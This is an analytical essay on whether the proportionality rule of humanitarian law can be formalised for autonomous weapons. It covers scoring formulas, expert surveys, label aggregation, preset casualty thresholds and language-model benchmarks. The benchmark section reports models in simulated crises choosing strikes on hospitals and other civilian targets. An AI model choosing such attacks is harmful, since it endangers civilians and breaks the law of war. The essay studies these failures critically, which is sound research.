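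When a score is broken into smaller parts, someone still has to choose how much each part counts. Earlier work calculates military advantage from narrower scores, such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) presents a weighting model of this general kind for software that advises commanders, and discusses how well it fits the reasonable commander standard. Suppose the tank scores 0.4 for ground gained and 0.9 for disruption, and *p* is 5. With equal weights, the overall advantage is 0.65, the limit is 3.25 deaths and the strike passes. If ground gained carries 80% of the weight, the advantage falls to 0.5, the limit falls to 2.5 and the strike fails.

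### What counts as harm or advantage

The results of more recent models depend heavily on what their designers decide to count. *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026) simulates attacks with and without psychological harm to civilians. The share of attacks rated proportionate falls more steeply when the model includes psychological harm. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* makes the same comparison using software that learns from rewards and penalties. Additional Protocol I covers "injury to civilians" but does not specify whether this includes psychological injury, so the designers have to take a position on a legal question.

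Formal measures of military advantage can also give strange results. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulation in which people and an AI system share a proportionality assessment, and the score for military advantage depends partly on how much authority the people delegate to the AI. When conditions become very uncertain, the simulation withdraws authority from the AI, and the advantage score falls sharply below zero while collateral damage stays high. The paper treats this withdrawal as the behaviour that military doctrine would expect. But the score is an odd measure of advantage in the legal sense, because stopping an enemy assault is worth the same to the side launching the strike whether a person or a machine made the assessment, unless that choice affects how likely the strike is to succeed.

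A negative score would also break the companion paper's proportionality test. If the advantage is −1 and the strike would kill 3 people, harm divided by advantage is −3, which is less than any positive *p*, so the software would classify the attack as legal. If the programmer writes the test as "harm is no greater than *p* times advantage", the same attack fails. With *p* = 5, for example, 3 is greater than −5. The two versions are equivalent for positive advantages, and a programmer could easily swap one for the other without noticing the difference.

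### What an experiment can check

Another companion paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), reports experiments verifying a system that controls a military device's compliance with the law. Experiments can show that software applies its tests correctly to the scores it receives, but showing that *p* should be 5 would require an independent way of knowing which attacks are excessive.

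Kwik and colleagues suggest checking the two halves of their model separately. Testers would measure the accuracy of the half that predicts and scores, for example how often the software identifies an object correctly, while lawyers and engineers would examine the legal tests. Measuring accuracy works well for predictions, since testers can compare an identification with the real object, but less well for scores, since they cannot observe a tank's true military advantage.

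The same limit applies to models with high reported accuracy. *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations based on SARSA and PPO Models* (Maathuis, 2026) compares two methods of learning from rewards and reports that one, PPO, consistently classified attacks with high accuracy but needed longer training. *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) combines learning from data with expert knowledge and reports gains in accuracy and explainability. Accuracy here means agreement with the answers the researchers treated as correct, so a model could reproduce those answers perfectly and still be wrong about the law if the answers were wrong.

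### What the formulas are good for

Zurek and colleagues present their framework as a way to identify the functions that a lawful system would need, not as a finished weapon. It is useful for that purpose because its modules have separate inputs and outputs. A commander could let a drone choose the least harmful angle of attack but still make the proportionality decision, and an army could use only the collateral damage estimate.

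Writing the rule as a formula also shows the judgements behind a decision. A commander who says that 3 deaths were acceptable may have overestimated the importance of the tank, underestimated the number of residents, or been willing to accept more deaths than other officers would. A record showing an advantage of 1, an estimate of 3 deaths and a *p* of 5 makes it possible to check each of these explanations separately. Staff can also rerun the calculation before the attack to see which number affects the answer most. With these values, raising the estimate from 3 deaths to 4 makes no difference, but discovering that the tank has broken down reverses the answer.

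People may treat the numbers as measurements. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying too heavily on computational models could displace the judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. An advantage score of 1 looks as objective on a screen as a distance of 40 metres, although a sensor measured the distance and an officer chose the score. Software could reduce the risk of confusing the two by showing who entered each number and why. If headquarters set *p* at 5 and a lieutenant scored the tank at 1, an investigator would know whom to question about each number.

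## Do experts agree enough to fix the numbers or train a machine?

Experiments show that experts respond to many of the right facts but disagree widely about how many civilian deaths an attack can justify. This matters because officers and lawyers seem the obvious people to supply the numbers that the published formulas still lack. If they broadly agreed, an engineer could put their numbers into a formula, or train software on their verdicts without one.

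### Asking experts for a number

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. They surveyed:

- 289 academics in law and in the philosophy of morality and war, from 11 countries;
- 234 military officers from the United States and Israel;
- 960 US citizens.

All participants read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. The researchers then looked at whether experts gave similar answers to the same case (convergence), whether the answers changed when a relevant fact changed (sensitivity), and whether biases had relatively little influence (robustness).

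The academics and officers understood the rule in the abstract and, unlike the other citizens, did well on sensitivity. But neither group of experts reached reasonable convergence. Statman and colleagues concluded that the rule may not protect civilians reliably even when armies try to follow it.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, an article about the research, adds that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. A manufacturer that based its limit on American officers' answers would therefore tend to build a more permissive weapon than one that used Israeli officers' answers. Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the missing number as a coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths, as *p* does in the formula by Zurek and colleagues. He had thought that "experts would help us to arrive at this value", but "they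 couldn't".

The good sensitivity result supports the consistency tests that need no exchange rate, but it gives no basis for setting the limit for the tank at 5 deaths rather than 2.

### Sixteen versions of one attack

An earlier experiment shows in more detail which facts affect experts' judgments. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports how 331 Israeli lawyers judged a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. About half were studying for a master's degree in law, and the rest worked in the public or private sector. The researchers wrote 16 versions of the plan, combining four goals with four levels of risk to people's rights, and randomly assigned one to each lawyer.

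The table shows how much each change to the plan raised or lowered the probability that a lawyer would judge it proportionate.

| Change to the plan | Effect, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is to prevent an attack, not to punish one | +20.0 | Yes |
| The attack to be prevented would be severe | −1.2 | No |
| The targets are senior | +7.6 | No |
| Capturing the targets is not feasible | +13.6 | Borderline |
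| The targets' car is outside the city | +23.7 | Yes |
| The targets are on a motorcycle, not in a car | +1.9 | No |

The lawyers cared whether bystanders were at risk and whether the killing would prevent an attack. They did not seem to care how severe that attack would have been, although severity is central to what the killing would achieve. The researchers warn that the wording or the sample size may explain this.

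The lawyers' politics mattered more than any of these facts. The probability of judging the plan proportionate was 90.9% for hawks, 78.1% for people in the centre and 52.1% for doves. However, hawks and doves adjusted their answers to the facts in much the same way. The link between politics and judgment is a correlation, because researchers can't assign political views at random.

A longer procedure did not help. Each lawyer answered separate questions about the goal, the plan's effectiveness, less harmful alternatives and the final balance. Plans that had to pass all four questions won approval less often, but these verdicts were no more responsive to the facts and no less tied to politics than verdicts on the balance alone. This suggests that a checklist may not bring experts closer to agreement.

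A better goal did not change how much weight lawyers gave to the risk, nor did the risk change how much weight they gave to the goal, so a simple formula that adds separate points for each would describe their answers fairly well. But each version had only about 20 lawyers, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Such a formula could also reproduce the lawyers' political leanings.

The experiment covered one country and one kind of attack, and all the plans were hypothetical. The researchers suspect that politics would matter less and facts would matter more in a real decision.

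### Politics and acceptable deaths

Later research found a similar political divide among the public. Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler (2025), in *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments*, ran six studies in Israel and the United States. Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, describes the usual set-up. After an enemy attack, a country is about to strike the enemy's military headquarters in a populated area. Participants gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable.

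People on the right consistently accepted more deaths than people on the left. This was true when the enemy was a real rival such as Iran or North Korea, when it was a strategic partner such as Egypt, and when both countries were fictional. It was also true whether participants imagined themselves as citizens of the attacking country or as outside observers. The best explanation was that people on the left put more weight on fairness and on avoiding harm to individuals. Loyalty to one's own group explained less of the difference.

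In the last study, the researchers showed participants data suggesting that their political side either largely accepted civilian casualties or strongly opposed them. The data changed what participants believed about their side but not their own answers. If officers are similar, telling them what their colleagues think may not bring their numbers closer together.

The divide between left and right is not inevitable, though. Reifen Tagar, Morgan and colleagues, in *When ideology matters*, surveyed 119 Jewish Israelis immediately after a war with Palestinians. Among people whose views on the conflict were not moral convictions, left and right differed little or not at all in accepting "collateral damage". Military officers might differ less than the public if they treat targeting as a professional task, but these studies cannot confirm that because they sampled the public. The studies of acceptable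 deaths also measured moral judgments, not legal ones.

### "I need more information"

In Just Security's *Surveying Proportionality*, the military lawyers and professors Blank, Corn and Jensen criticise two such surveys of the public. Each described a target and a number of civilian casualties and asked whether the attack was proportionate, yes or no. They think the only reasonable answer is "I need more information", because a commander would want to know how the target fits into the operation, which weapons are available, when civilians come and go, and whether there will be another chance to strike. Few members of the public would know how to use this information, and the legal standard is a reasonable commander's judgement, not public opinion.

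The last point is weaker against the study by Statman and colleagues, which surveyed officers as well as academics. The point about missing information applies to any short scenario. Suppose officers in a survey know only that the tank is supporting an assault. One assumes it will kill 4 soldiers and accepts up to 4 civilian deaths. Another assumes it will kill 40 and accepts up to 40. Their answers differ by a factor of ten, although both accept up to one civilian death for each soldier saved.

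Researchers can reduce this problem by stating how many soldiers are at risk, or by asking participants what they assumed. Elad-Strenger and colleagues asked a similar question, about how many deaths participants thought were unavoidable for the strike to succeed. If people who make the same assumptions still give different numbers, they are probably weighing lives differently.

The objection also applies to machine learning, because if a commander cannot judge an attack from two lines of text, software cannot learn to do so from two-line examples. Somebody would have to write down everything that mattered in each training example, including things a commander notices without being asked.

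### Are some of the experts wrong?

Disagreement does not prove that there is no right answer. People also disagree about long sums and about how many residents are at home. If the experts' mistakes were random, their answers would scatter around the right number, and an average over many experts would come close to it. Suppose each answer equals the right number plus a shared error *b* plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average of *n* independent answers is

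*b*² + σ²/*n*

Asking more people reduces the random part of the error but not the bias they share. With σ = 6 deaths and *n* = 100 officers, the random part falls to about 0.6 deaths. If the officers share a tendency to set the limit 3 deaths too high, their average will still be about 3 too high.

The experiments on ideology suggest that much of the disagreement is systematic. Hawks and doves differed in a predictable way, so averaging a larger panel of hawks would only give a more precise estimate of what hawks think. The experiments don't show which group is right. The hawks may be too permissive, the doves may be too strict, or both may be within the range that the law allows. If the law allows reasonable commanders to differ, some of the disagreement is not error.

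A more practical problem is that nobody can check the answers, because no later observation will show that the tank was worth 4 civilian deaths rather than 3. It is consistent to believe that a right number exists, but that doesn't tell an engineer how to find it.

A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests using virtue ethics, which asks how a person of good character would act. This may help to train officers, but good character is even harder to specify than an exchange rate. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would focus instead on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. A computer can check much of this, such as whether someone estimated the deaths, but two armies could follow the same process and still disagree about whether 3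 deaths are too many.

### What would a machine learn from?

Engineers could train software on examples instead of writing down a limit. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input, such as a description of an attack, with a label, such as "excessive" or "not excessive". The software adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. This method requires people to supply the labels, but not to state the conditions for a lawful attack.

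Each training example for proportionality should pair what the commander knew or could have found out with a verdict on the decision at that moment. Court judgments come closest, but there are far too few of them, and they concern cases serious enough to reach a court. Armies have many more records but often classify them. Those records would also contain armies' verdicts on their own attacks, so software trained on them would learn what an army had approved, not necessarily what was lawful.

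Casualty figures are easier to obtain but make bad labels, because the result of an attack does not determine whether it was lawful. Totals for a whole campaign do not help, because the law requires examining particular attacks. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* points out that these ratios also depend on where civilians move, how the enemy fights and how people report deaths.

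Some methods need fewer labels but leave open how to score proportionality. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way for an autonomous system to work out how much weight to give different ethical considerations. Its example is a weapon that has to trade proportionality against protecting its own side's forces, and it assumes that the weapon can already score proportionality reliably. The method sets the weight of that score but doesn't determine what score 3 deaths beside a tank should get.

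This leaves experts as the main source of labels. A developer could pay a panel of officers to judge thousands of invented attacks. That would get around the secrecy and small number of real cases, but the officers would still disagree.

### What averaging does to disagreement

Suppose five officers state the most civilian deaths they would accept to stop the assaulting tank, and they answer 1, 2, 2, 5 and 40. These numbers are invented. Software that has to predict one number *c* for all five will choose the one that minimises its training error, and this depends on how the programmer measures error:

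- **Squared error.** The software minimises Σ(*yᵢ* − *c*)², which gives the mean, 10.
- **Absolute error.** The software minimises Σ|*yᵢ* − *c*|, which gives the median, 2.

The strike on the tank, with 3 expected deaths, passes if the limit is 10 and fails if it is 2. The officers' answers are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on a technical choice that most of them would never hear about. None of the five proposed a limit equal to the mean, which is so high only because one officer answered 40.

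The programmer could ask for yes-or-no verdicts instead. Two of the five officers would approve the strike, because only two of their limits are 3 or more. Software trained with the usual error measure for probabilities, called log loss, chooses *q* to minimise

−[2 log *q* + 3 log(1 − *q*)]

The minimum is at *q* = 2/5, the share of officers who approve. This accurately summarizes the panel, but the weapon must either fire or not fire, so someone has to decide whether 40% approval is enough, and the officers' votes do not settle that.

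The make-up of the panel matters too. Suppose a developer labels an attack lawful only if at least two-thirds of the panel approve. If panels voted in line with the percentages in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, the developer would label the average plan lawful with a large panel of hawks and unlawful with a large panel of doves.

Majority votes can even contradict each other. Suppose three officers assess the strike on two points, and each approves it only if it passes both:

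| Officer | No smaller bomb would do | Harm is not excessive | Approves the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each officer's labels are consistent, but under the majority labels the strike meets both conditions yet should not go ahead. Software trained on all three columns would have to get at least one column wrong.

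Developers can avoid these problems by keeping only the cases on which everyone agrees. The remaining labels are reliable, but most of the remaining cases are easy, so high accuracy on them is little evidence that a machine would judge a hard case like the tank correctly.

### Tests of language models

Language models are trained on vast amounts of text, including legal texts, so they can assess an attack without a set of cases labelled for the purpose. Researchers have begun to test how well they do this.

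Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, from October 2025, tested three models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each model played 30 simulated crises, ten in each of three regions. In each simulation, six copies of the model acted as six countries for 14 turns, each choosing up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy and strikes on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals.

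LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o chose 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one in about two-thirds of its simulations, and Gemini-2.5 did so in about one-sixth. Drinkall also assigned each dual-use or civilian strike a fixed number of expected deaths, adapting the casualty limits that US forces have used. The number was 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, based on three past attacks for each kind of target. The chosen strikes averaged 16.5 expected deaths in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones.

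These results are worrying, but they mostly concern distinction, the duty to attack only military objectives. Judging a direct attack on a hospital full of patients doesn't require a difficult proportionality assessment. The benchmark gives military targets no civilian harm score, so a strike on a tank beside an apartment block would count as harmless to civilians. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the benchmark has no human baseline.

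*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about US military rules. Most models scored above 90%, and the best reached 95.4%. One question describes an attack on a valuable target that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly by reproducing the rule, without assessing whether 15 deaths are excessive. Johns and colleagues had several people review a sample of the questions and removed any the reviewers disagreed on. This is sensible for a test of knowledge, but it removes the sort of case that divides experts.

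A harder test used newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, in January and February 2026. The models had to write a plan of action, and their compliance score was the share of legal constraints that the plan respected. Five of the nine could also reason at length before answering:

| Model | Compliance | Compliance with extended reasoning |
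|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 42.4% |

The last model is small enough to run on a laptop. Small models sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without accounting for hospitals' legal protection. The leading models made subtler mistakes and sometimes misjudged proportionality when several military aims competed. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, more than any other kind.

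Three of the nine language models tested also scored the plans. They used checklists in which three experts in military law had broken each rule into specific questions. For proportionality, the checklist compared expected advantage with expected harm, based on precedents. The experts had therefore made much of the difficult judgement before scoring began, and three other experts might have written a different checklist.

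Li and colleagues also had five models judge, with and without the checklists, whether the plans in a sample of 27 scenarios broke the law. The models' verdicts matched the consensus of human experts 88.9% of the time on average with the checklists and 71.1% without them. The best model without a checklist, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the experts on 21 of the 27. The reported error rates imply that the experts considered 14 of the plans unlawful, so a program that always answered "unlawful" would have matched them on those 14.

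Conflicting information caused more trouble. Replacing 40% of the details with contradictory reports lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for the quality of its military decisions from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict. Such a model might do badly if one source said the tank's crew had left and another said the assault was about to begin.

In 2023, Zurek and colleagues were answering the claim that nobody could build such rules into AI. That claim, in its broad form, no longer fits the evidence. Models from early 2026 could read an unfamiliar scenario, identify most of the legal constraints and write a plan that respected them, and developers have released stronger models since. But the test covered nine models and no officers, so the scores do not show whether officers would have done better or worse. Where experts disagree, even a higher score would not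 show that a model had found the right limit.

### Measuring ethical difficulty

DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, is also trying to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. It has awarded seven contracts for this work under a programme called ASIMOV. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". According to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, the programme has two phases and lasts 24 months.

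One contractor, Kitware (2024), received $3.9 million to develop a benchmark covering military ethics, the laws of war and the commander's intent. The simulation company Duality AI (2025) announced that it was working with Kitware on the programme. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which staff from both companies helped write, describes a benchmark that appears to come from this work.

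REBAR takes five broad principles, including that a system should be "reliable" and "governable", and breaks them down into 135 things that a simulator can observe, such as whether a drone detects a vehicle. A table rates the conditions of each test from 10 to 100. For detecting vehicles, the conditions are the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. The difficulty of the test is the lowest of these ratings. If heavy rain rates 80 but the drone is flying at the lowest altitude, which rates 10, the difficulty is 10.

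The combined score for a run is the lowest difficulty rating among the tests the system passes, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of tests passed. A system that passes tests rated 30 and 80 scores 30 with 100% confidence. If it passes only the harder test, it scores 80 with 50% confidence. Comparing scores alone would therefore favor the system that failed a test.

This can measure important abilities, such as recognising a tank in the rain, which a drone should be able to do before it is used to attack tanks. But making the tank harder to see doesn't test whether the drone can judge how many deaths would be too many. Diller and colleagues demonstrated REBAR with a drone that looks for equipment such as a mobile radar and reports its position, so it never has to decide whether to fire. The simulator can also add more bystanders, but the benchmark would need agreed verdicts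 to mark a decision to fire among them as right or wrong, and the surveys did not show such agreement.

A disputed score does less harm in a classroom, where a cadet who thinks it is wrong can argue with the instructor. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes software that scores the ethics of tactical decisions to teach officers to use lethal autonomous weapons responsibly.

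### Could the trained model be the specification?

A trained model is exact in the sense that it always gives the same answer to the same input if engineers freeze its internal numbers and remove any randomness. They could then define an attack as excessive whenever the model's output is above 0.5, and a computer could check that condition.

This would formally specify the model's output, not the proportionality rule. If the model classified a strike as proportionate when every officer thought it outrageous, the strike would pass the test by definition. To call the model mistaken, the engineers would need another standard, which would again be the officers' judgment. A new version of the model would also change the condition, even if the law stayed the same.

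Engineers can read a written limit such as "no more than 5 deaths for a tank" and know that it forbids 6. They cannot read a model's internal numbers this way, so they have to test the model on cases. Suppose it agrees with a panel of officers on all *n* test cases. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of this is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *e* is more than about 3/*n*. A perfect result on 136 scenarios would still be compatible with an error rate of about 2.2%, or 22 wrong verdicts in every 1,000 attacks. This estimate also assumes that real attacks resemble the test cases, and an enemy has a strong incentive to make them differ.

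The model would also need a description of each attack. An officer who types "tank supporting imminent assault" has already made much of the judgement. If the model instead produces the description from drone footage and intercepted messages, testers have to check that step as well.

Testers could still run thousands of simulated strikes, have a good model flag those that look excessive, and send only the flagged ones to officers. This would save the officers a great deal of time, but it would miss any mistake that the model shares with the weapon. Shared mistakes are most likely if developers trained both on the same labels.

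## Can a conservative threshold stand in for the judgement?

Officers who disagree about whether destroying a tank is worth three civilian deaths may still agree that it is worth one. If so, humans could set that low limit before an attack, and a weapon would only have to stay within it. The weapon would not carry out many lawful attacks, but it would need neither an exact exchange rate nor training on disputed verdicts.

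### Setting the limit before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) wrote *Out of the Loop* in reply to Human Rights Watch, which wanted to ban autonomous weapons partly because it thought no robot could reproduce the human judgement that proportionality requires. They also doubted that machines would soon assess military advantage well, but thought a weapon would not need to if a human gave it a maximum level of civilian harm for each kind of target. The weapon would estimate the harm, much as military staffs already do, and would break off the attack or ask a human what to do if the estimate exceeded the maximum.

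On this view, humans make the judgement when they choose the maximum, and again when a commander decides to launch the weapon in a particular place. The maximum need not be exactly right, because the law requires reasonable decisions, not perfect ones. Schmitt and Thurnher also warned that a ban on autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths, since they might be more precise than the weapons an army would use instead.

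Rebecca Crootof adds, in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015), that an autonomous weapon is a weapon and not a commander, so the reasonable commander standard applies to the person who authorises its use. That person has to judge only what the weapon might do within its set area and time, not every situation that could arise in war. Her example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. The commander does not know which radars it will hit, but does know that it will attack only radars, in one area and for a limited time.

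### Three ways to decide in advance

The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) turns this idea into three methods. He writes about ethics rather than law but uses the legal wording of the rule. He believes weapons used in these ways would meet even a stricter standard, under which an attack is wrong unless it is clearly proportionate.

The first method is to use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or to let it attack only when no civilian harm is expected. Zając thinks this would cover most targets at sea, almost all targets in the air, and some on land, such as those in deserts and fortified zones. A machine could also take risks that no army would ask of a soldier, such as holding fire until the enemy shoots first, which might let it avoid harming civilians elsewhere too. Armies now mostly use autonomous weapons in roughly this way. The ICRC reports that the weapons' usual targets are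 missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, but that these limits are loosening.

In the second method, a commander decides beforehand how much civilian harm destroying one named target would justify. For a certain railway bridge tonight, the limit might be 4 civilian deaths. The weapon flies to the bridge, estimates how many civilians the attack would kill, and attacks only if the estimate is 4 or less. Zając compares this with a pilot whose orders state how much harm is acceptable. Pilots often know less than their commanders about why a target matters, and a pilot, unlike software, may be tempted to lower the estimate because he wants the strike to go ahead.

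The third method puts a "price tag" on a class of targets. A commander sends the weapon to find and destroy tanks, artillery or air defences in one sector during a set period, without knowing which ones it will find. Every few days, the staff decide how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying a typical tank in that sector. Zając relies on William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, who wrote that the "generic military advantage" of attacking a kind of object "may be known in advance". Whatever a particular tank is doing, destroying it usually leaves the enemy with one tank fewer. The weapon could not recognise any further advantage, such as stopping an imminent assault, so Zając would count such an advantage as zero.

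### What makes a threshold conservative

Schmitt and Thurnher say that a preset limit must "either be very conservative or be adjustable". They suggest that one civilian death per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. For a formal specification, a threshold is conservative if it permits no unlawful attacks, though it may refuse some lawful ones. Even a limit as low as one death per tank may permit unlawful attacks.

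For proportionality, this definition depends on two estimates. Let *h*(x) be the harm that the attacker should expect from attack x, and *a*(x) the military advantage. Let *L*(*a*) be the most harm that is not excessive for an advantage of *a*. Nobody can state *L* exactly, but a greater advantage never lowers it. The weapon calculates a high estimate of harm, *u*(x), and attacks only if *u*(x) is no more than the threshold *T*. The threshold is conservative if two conditions hold for every attack the weapon might make:

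- *h*(x) ≤ *u*(x), so the weapon never underestimates the harm;
- *T* ≤ *L*(*a*ₘᵢₙ), where *a*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest advantage that any of these attacks could bring.

It then follows that

*h*(x) ≤ *u*(x) ≤ *T* ≤ *L*(*a*ₘᵢₙ) ≤ *L*(*a*(x)),

so the harm is not excessive. The staff do not have to know the right limit for every level of advantage. They need only one number that is safely below the limit for the least valuable target.

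It is hard to guarantee that the weapon never underestimates the harm. An upper estimate that is high enough 95% of the time is too low in 1 attack out of 20. The law does not set a percentage that engineers could use instead of a guarantee. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject the idea that one fixed level of certainty applies to targeting decisions, including decisions about collateral damage.

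The threshold also has to cover every kind of harm the law counts, not only deaths. A conservative specification would need separate limits on injuries and on damage to homes and essential services, or one very strict limit covering them all.

### Why zero is special

If the threshold is zero, the staff can apply the proportionality rule without considering military advantage. Zero harm is never excessive, even when the attack gains nothing, so *L*(*a*) cannot be less than zero. A zero threshold is therefore the safest form of Zając's first method, though the target must still be a military objective.

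Taken literally, though, a limit of zero would forbid almost every attack on land. Under the law, every object that is not a military objective is civilian, so even a pothole in a country road counts as civilian damage. Zając would ignore damage this slight. Someone then has to define what is negligible, but a mistake in that definition matters much less than a mistake about lives.

A more serious problem is that detecting no civilians is different from expecting to harm none. Suppose that in 2% of strikes where the sensors detect no civilians, the blast kills one they missed. The expected harm is 0.02 deaths per strike, or about 10 deaths over 500 strikes. A commander who knows about the 2% cannot claim to expect no deaths. The weapon's limit is in effect slightly above zero, so the military advantage of each strike must again be weighed against the expected harm.

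### The tank with a limit of 1

Suppose the weapon applies Schmitt and Thurnher's limit of one civilian death per tank. In the evening, the estimate for the tank beside the apartment block is 3 deaths, with a range of 1 to 8. Suppose the estimate falls to 0.2 at midday, when most residents are out, with an upper estimate of 1.

| Version | Estimated deaths | With a limit of 1 | Is the harm excessive? |
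|---|---|---|---|
| Assault, evening | 3 (1 to 8) | Refused | Reasonable commanders may disagree |
| Assault, midday | 0.2 (0 to 1) | Permitted | Almost certainly not |
| Abandoned, evening | 3 (1 to 8) | Refused | Yes |
| Abandoned, midday | 0.2 (0 to 1) | Permitted | Yes, if destroying the tank brings no advantage |

Refusing to attack the assaulting tank in the evening does not break the proportionality rule, which forbids some attacks but never requires one. However, the commander's own soldiers may die as a result, or the commander may use a less precise weapon instead.

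The software's real failure is permitting the midday strike on the abandoned tank. It does so because its upper estimate of deaths is 1, the same as for the assaulting tank, and it checks nothing else. If the abandoned tank is useless to the enemy, even 0.2 expected deaths are excessive. In the evening the software correctly forbids the strike on the abandoned tank, but only because so many people are at home.

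A limit of 0.5 would stop this strike, but would permit one on the same useless tank if the upper estimate of harm were 0.4. Any limit above zero has the same problem. Such a limit is conservative only if every target the weapon might attack offers enough military advantage to justify the harm the limit allows.

### Does every tank have a minimum value?

Zając recognises that some tanks have little or no military value, for example because the enemy is about to surrender, the unit is permanently stranded on an unimportant island, or the crew has abandoned a broken-down tank. He thought in 2023 that a weapon would probably fail to recognise an inoperable tank, and he accepts that a needless strike cannot justify civilian harm. But he argues that nobody can require a weapon to make no mistakes, since soldiers making split-second decisions also attack wrecks. Destroying an abandoned tank may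 also prevent the enemy from recovering it. Commanders must therefore consider how likely the weapon is to attack abandoned tanks.

This reply replaces the floor with an average. Suppose, as in the earlier formula, that destroying a working tank scores 1 and destroying an abandoned one scores 0.1. If a share *q* of the tanks that the weapon attacks are working, the expected advantage is

*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*).

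A commander who would accept 5 deaths for a score of 1 needs an expected advantage of at least 0.2 to accept 1 death, which requires at least 1 in 9 of the tanks to be working. A commander who would accept only 2 deaths for a score of 1 needs at least 0.5, which requires at least 4 in 9 to be working. After a retreat, when the roads may be full of abandoned vehicles, a limit of 1 death could be too high for both commanders.

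An average value for tanks may be good enough if nobody could have told the tanks apart, but not if a drone has already filmed the crew of one walking away. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object under attack and continues until that object has been identified. Humans therefore cannot complete the proportionality assessment when they activate the weapon unless they have already verified the target. This is a serious objection to assigning values to types of target in advance, because the weapon finds the individual tank only after launch. It matters less for a named target that humans can verify beforehand.

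Engineers can raise the floor by narrowing the class of targets. For example, they could limit the weapon to tanks that its sensors have detected firing within the past few minutes. This would exclude the broken-down tank, but also a working tank whose crew was lying in wait. In August 2026 the ICRC recommended limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. This broader restriction would help less, because it would exclude houses and bridges, whose military value depends on how the enemy uses them, but not broken-down tanks, which are still military by nature.

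Schmitt and Thurnher's other option is an adjustable limit. A human could change it before launch or by radio. More advanced software could raise the limit by itself when a tank was heading towards the front, or when it found several tanks together, since a group poses a greater threat than one. But these signs can mislead, because a group of tanks may be in a repair yard. One draft from the United Nations talks, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would prevent a weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without human intervention. A cautious engineer could let the software lower the limit but allow only a human to raise it.

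### Old limits and repeated attacks

A limit that was right when the staff set it can be wrong by the time the weapon applies it. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attack on a command post that is expected to kill five civilians. Destroying the post early in a war brings a greater advantage than destroying it when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Zając therefore gives each judgement an "expiry date". A railway line that supplies the enemy will probably still matter tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.

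Choosing an expiry date is much harder than enforcing it, which a programmer can do exactly by having the weapon check its clock before every attack. Sari notes that it is still an open question how long an assessment stays valid after someone activates the weapon. Zając compares a weapon that has not received news of a surrender to a soldier who is out of radio contact, since neither can act on information that has not arrived. The comparison is fair as a point about blame, but a soldier who sees the enemy waving white flags can stop, whereas the weapon will stop only if it can recognise a surrender.

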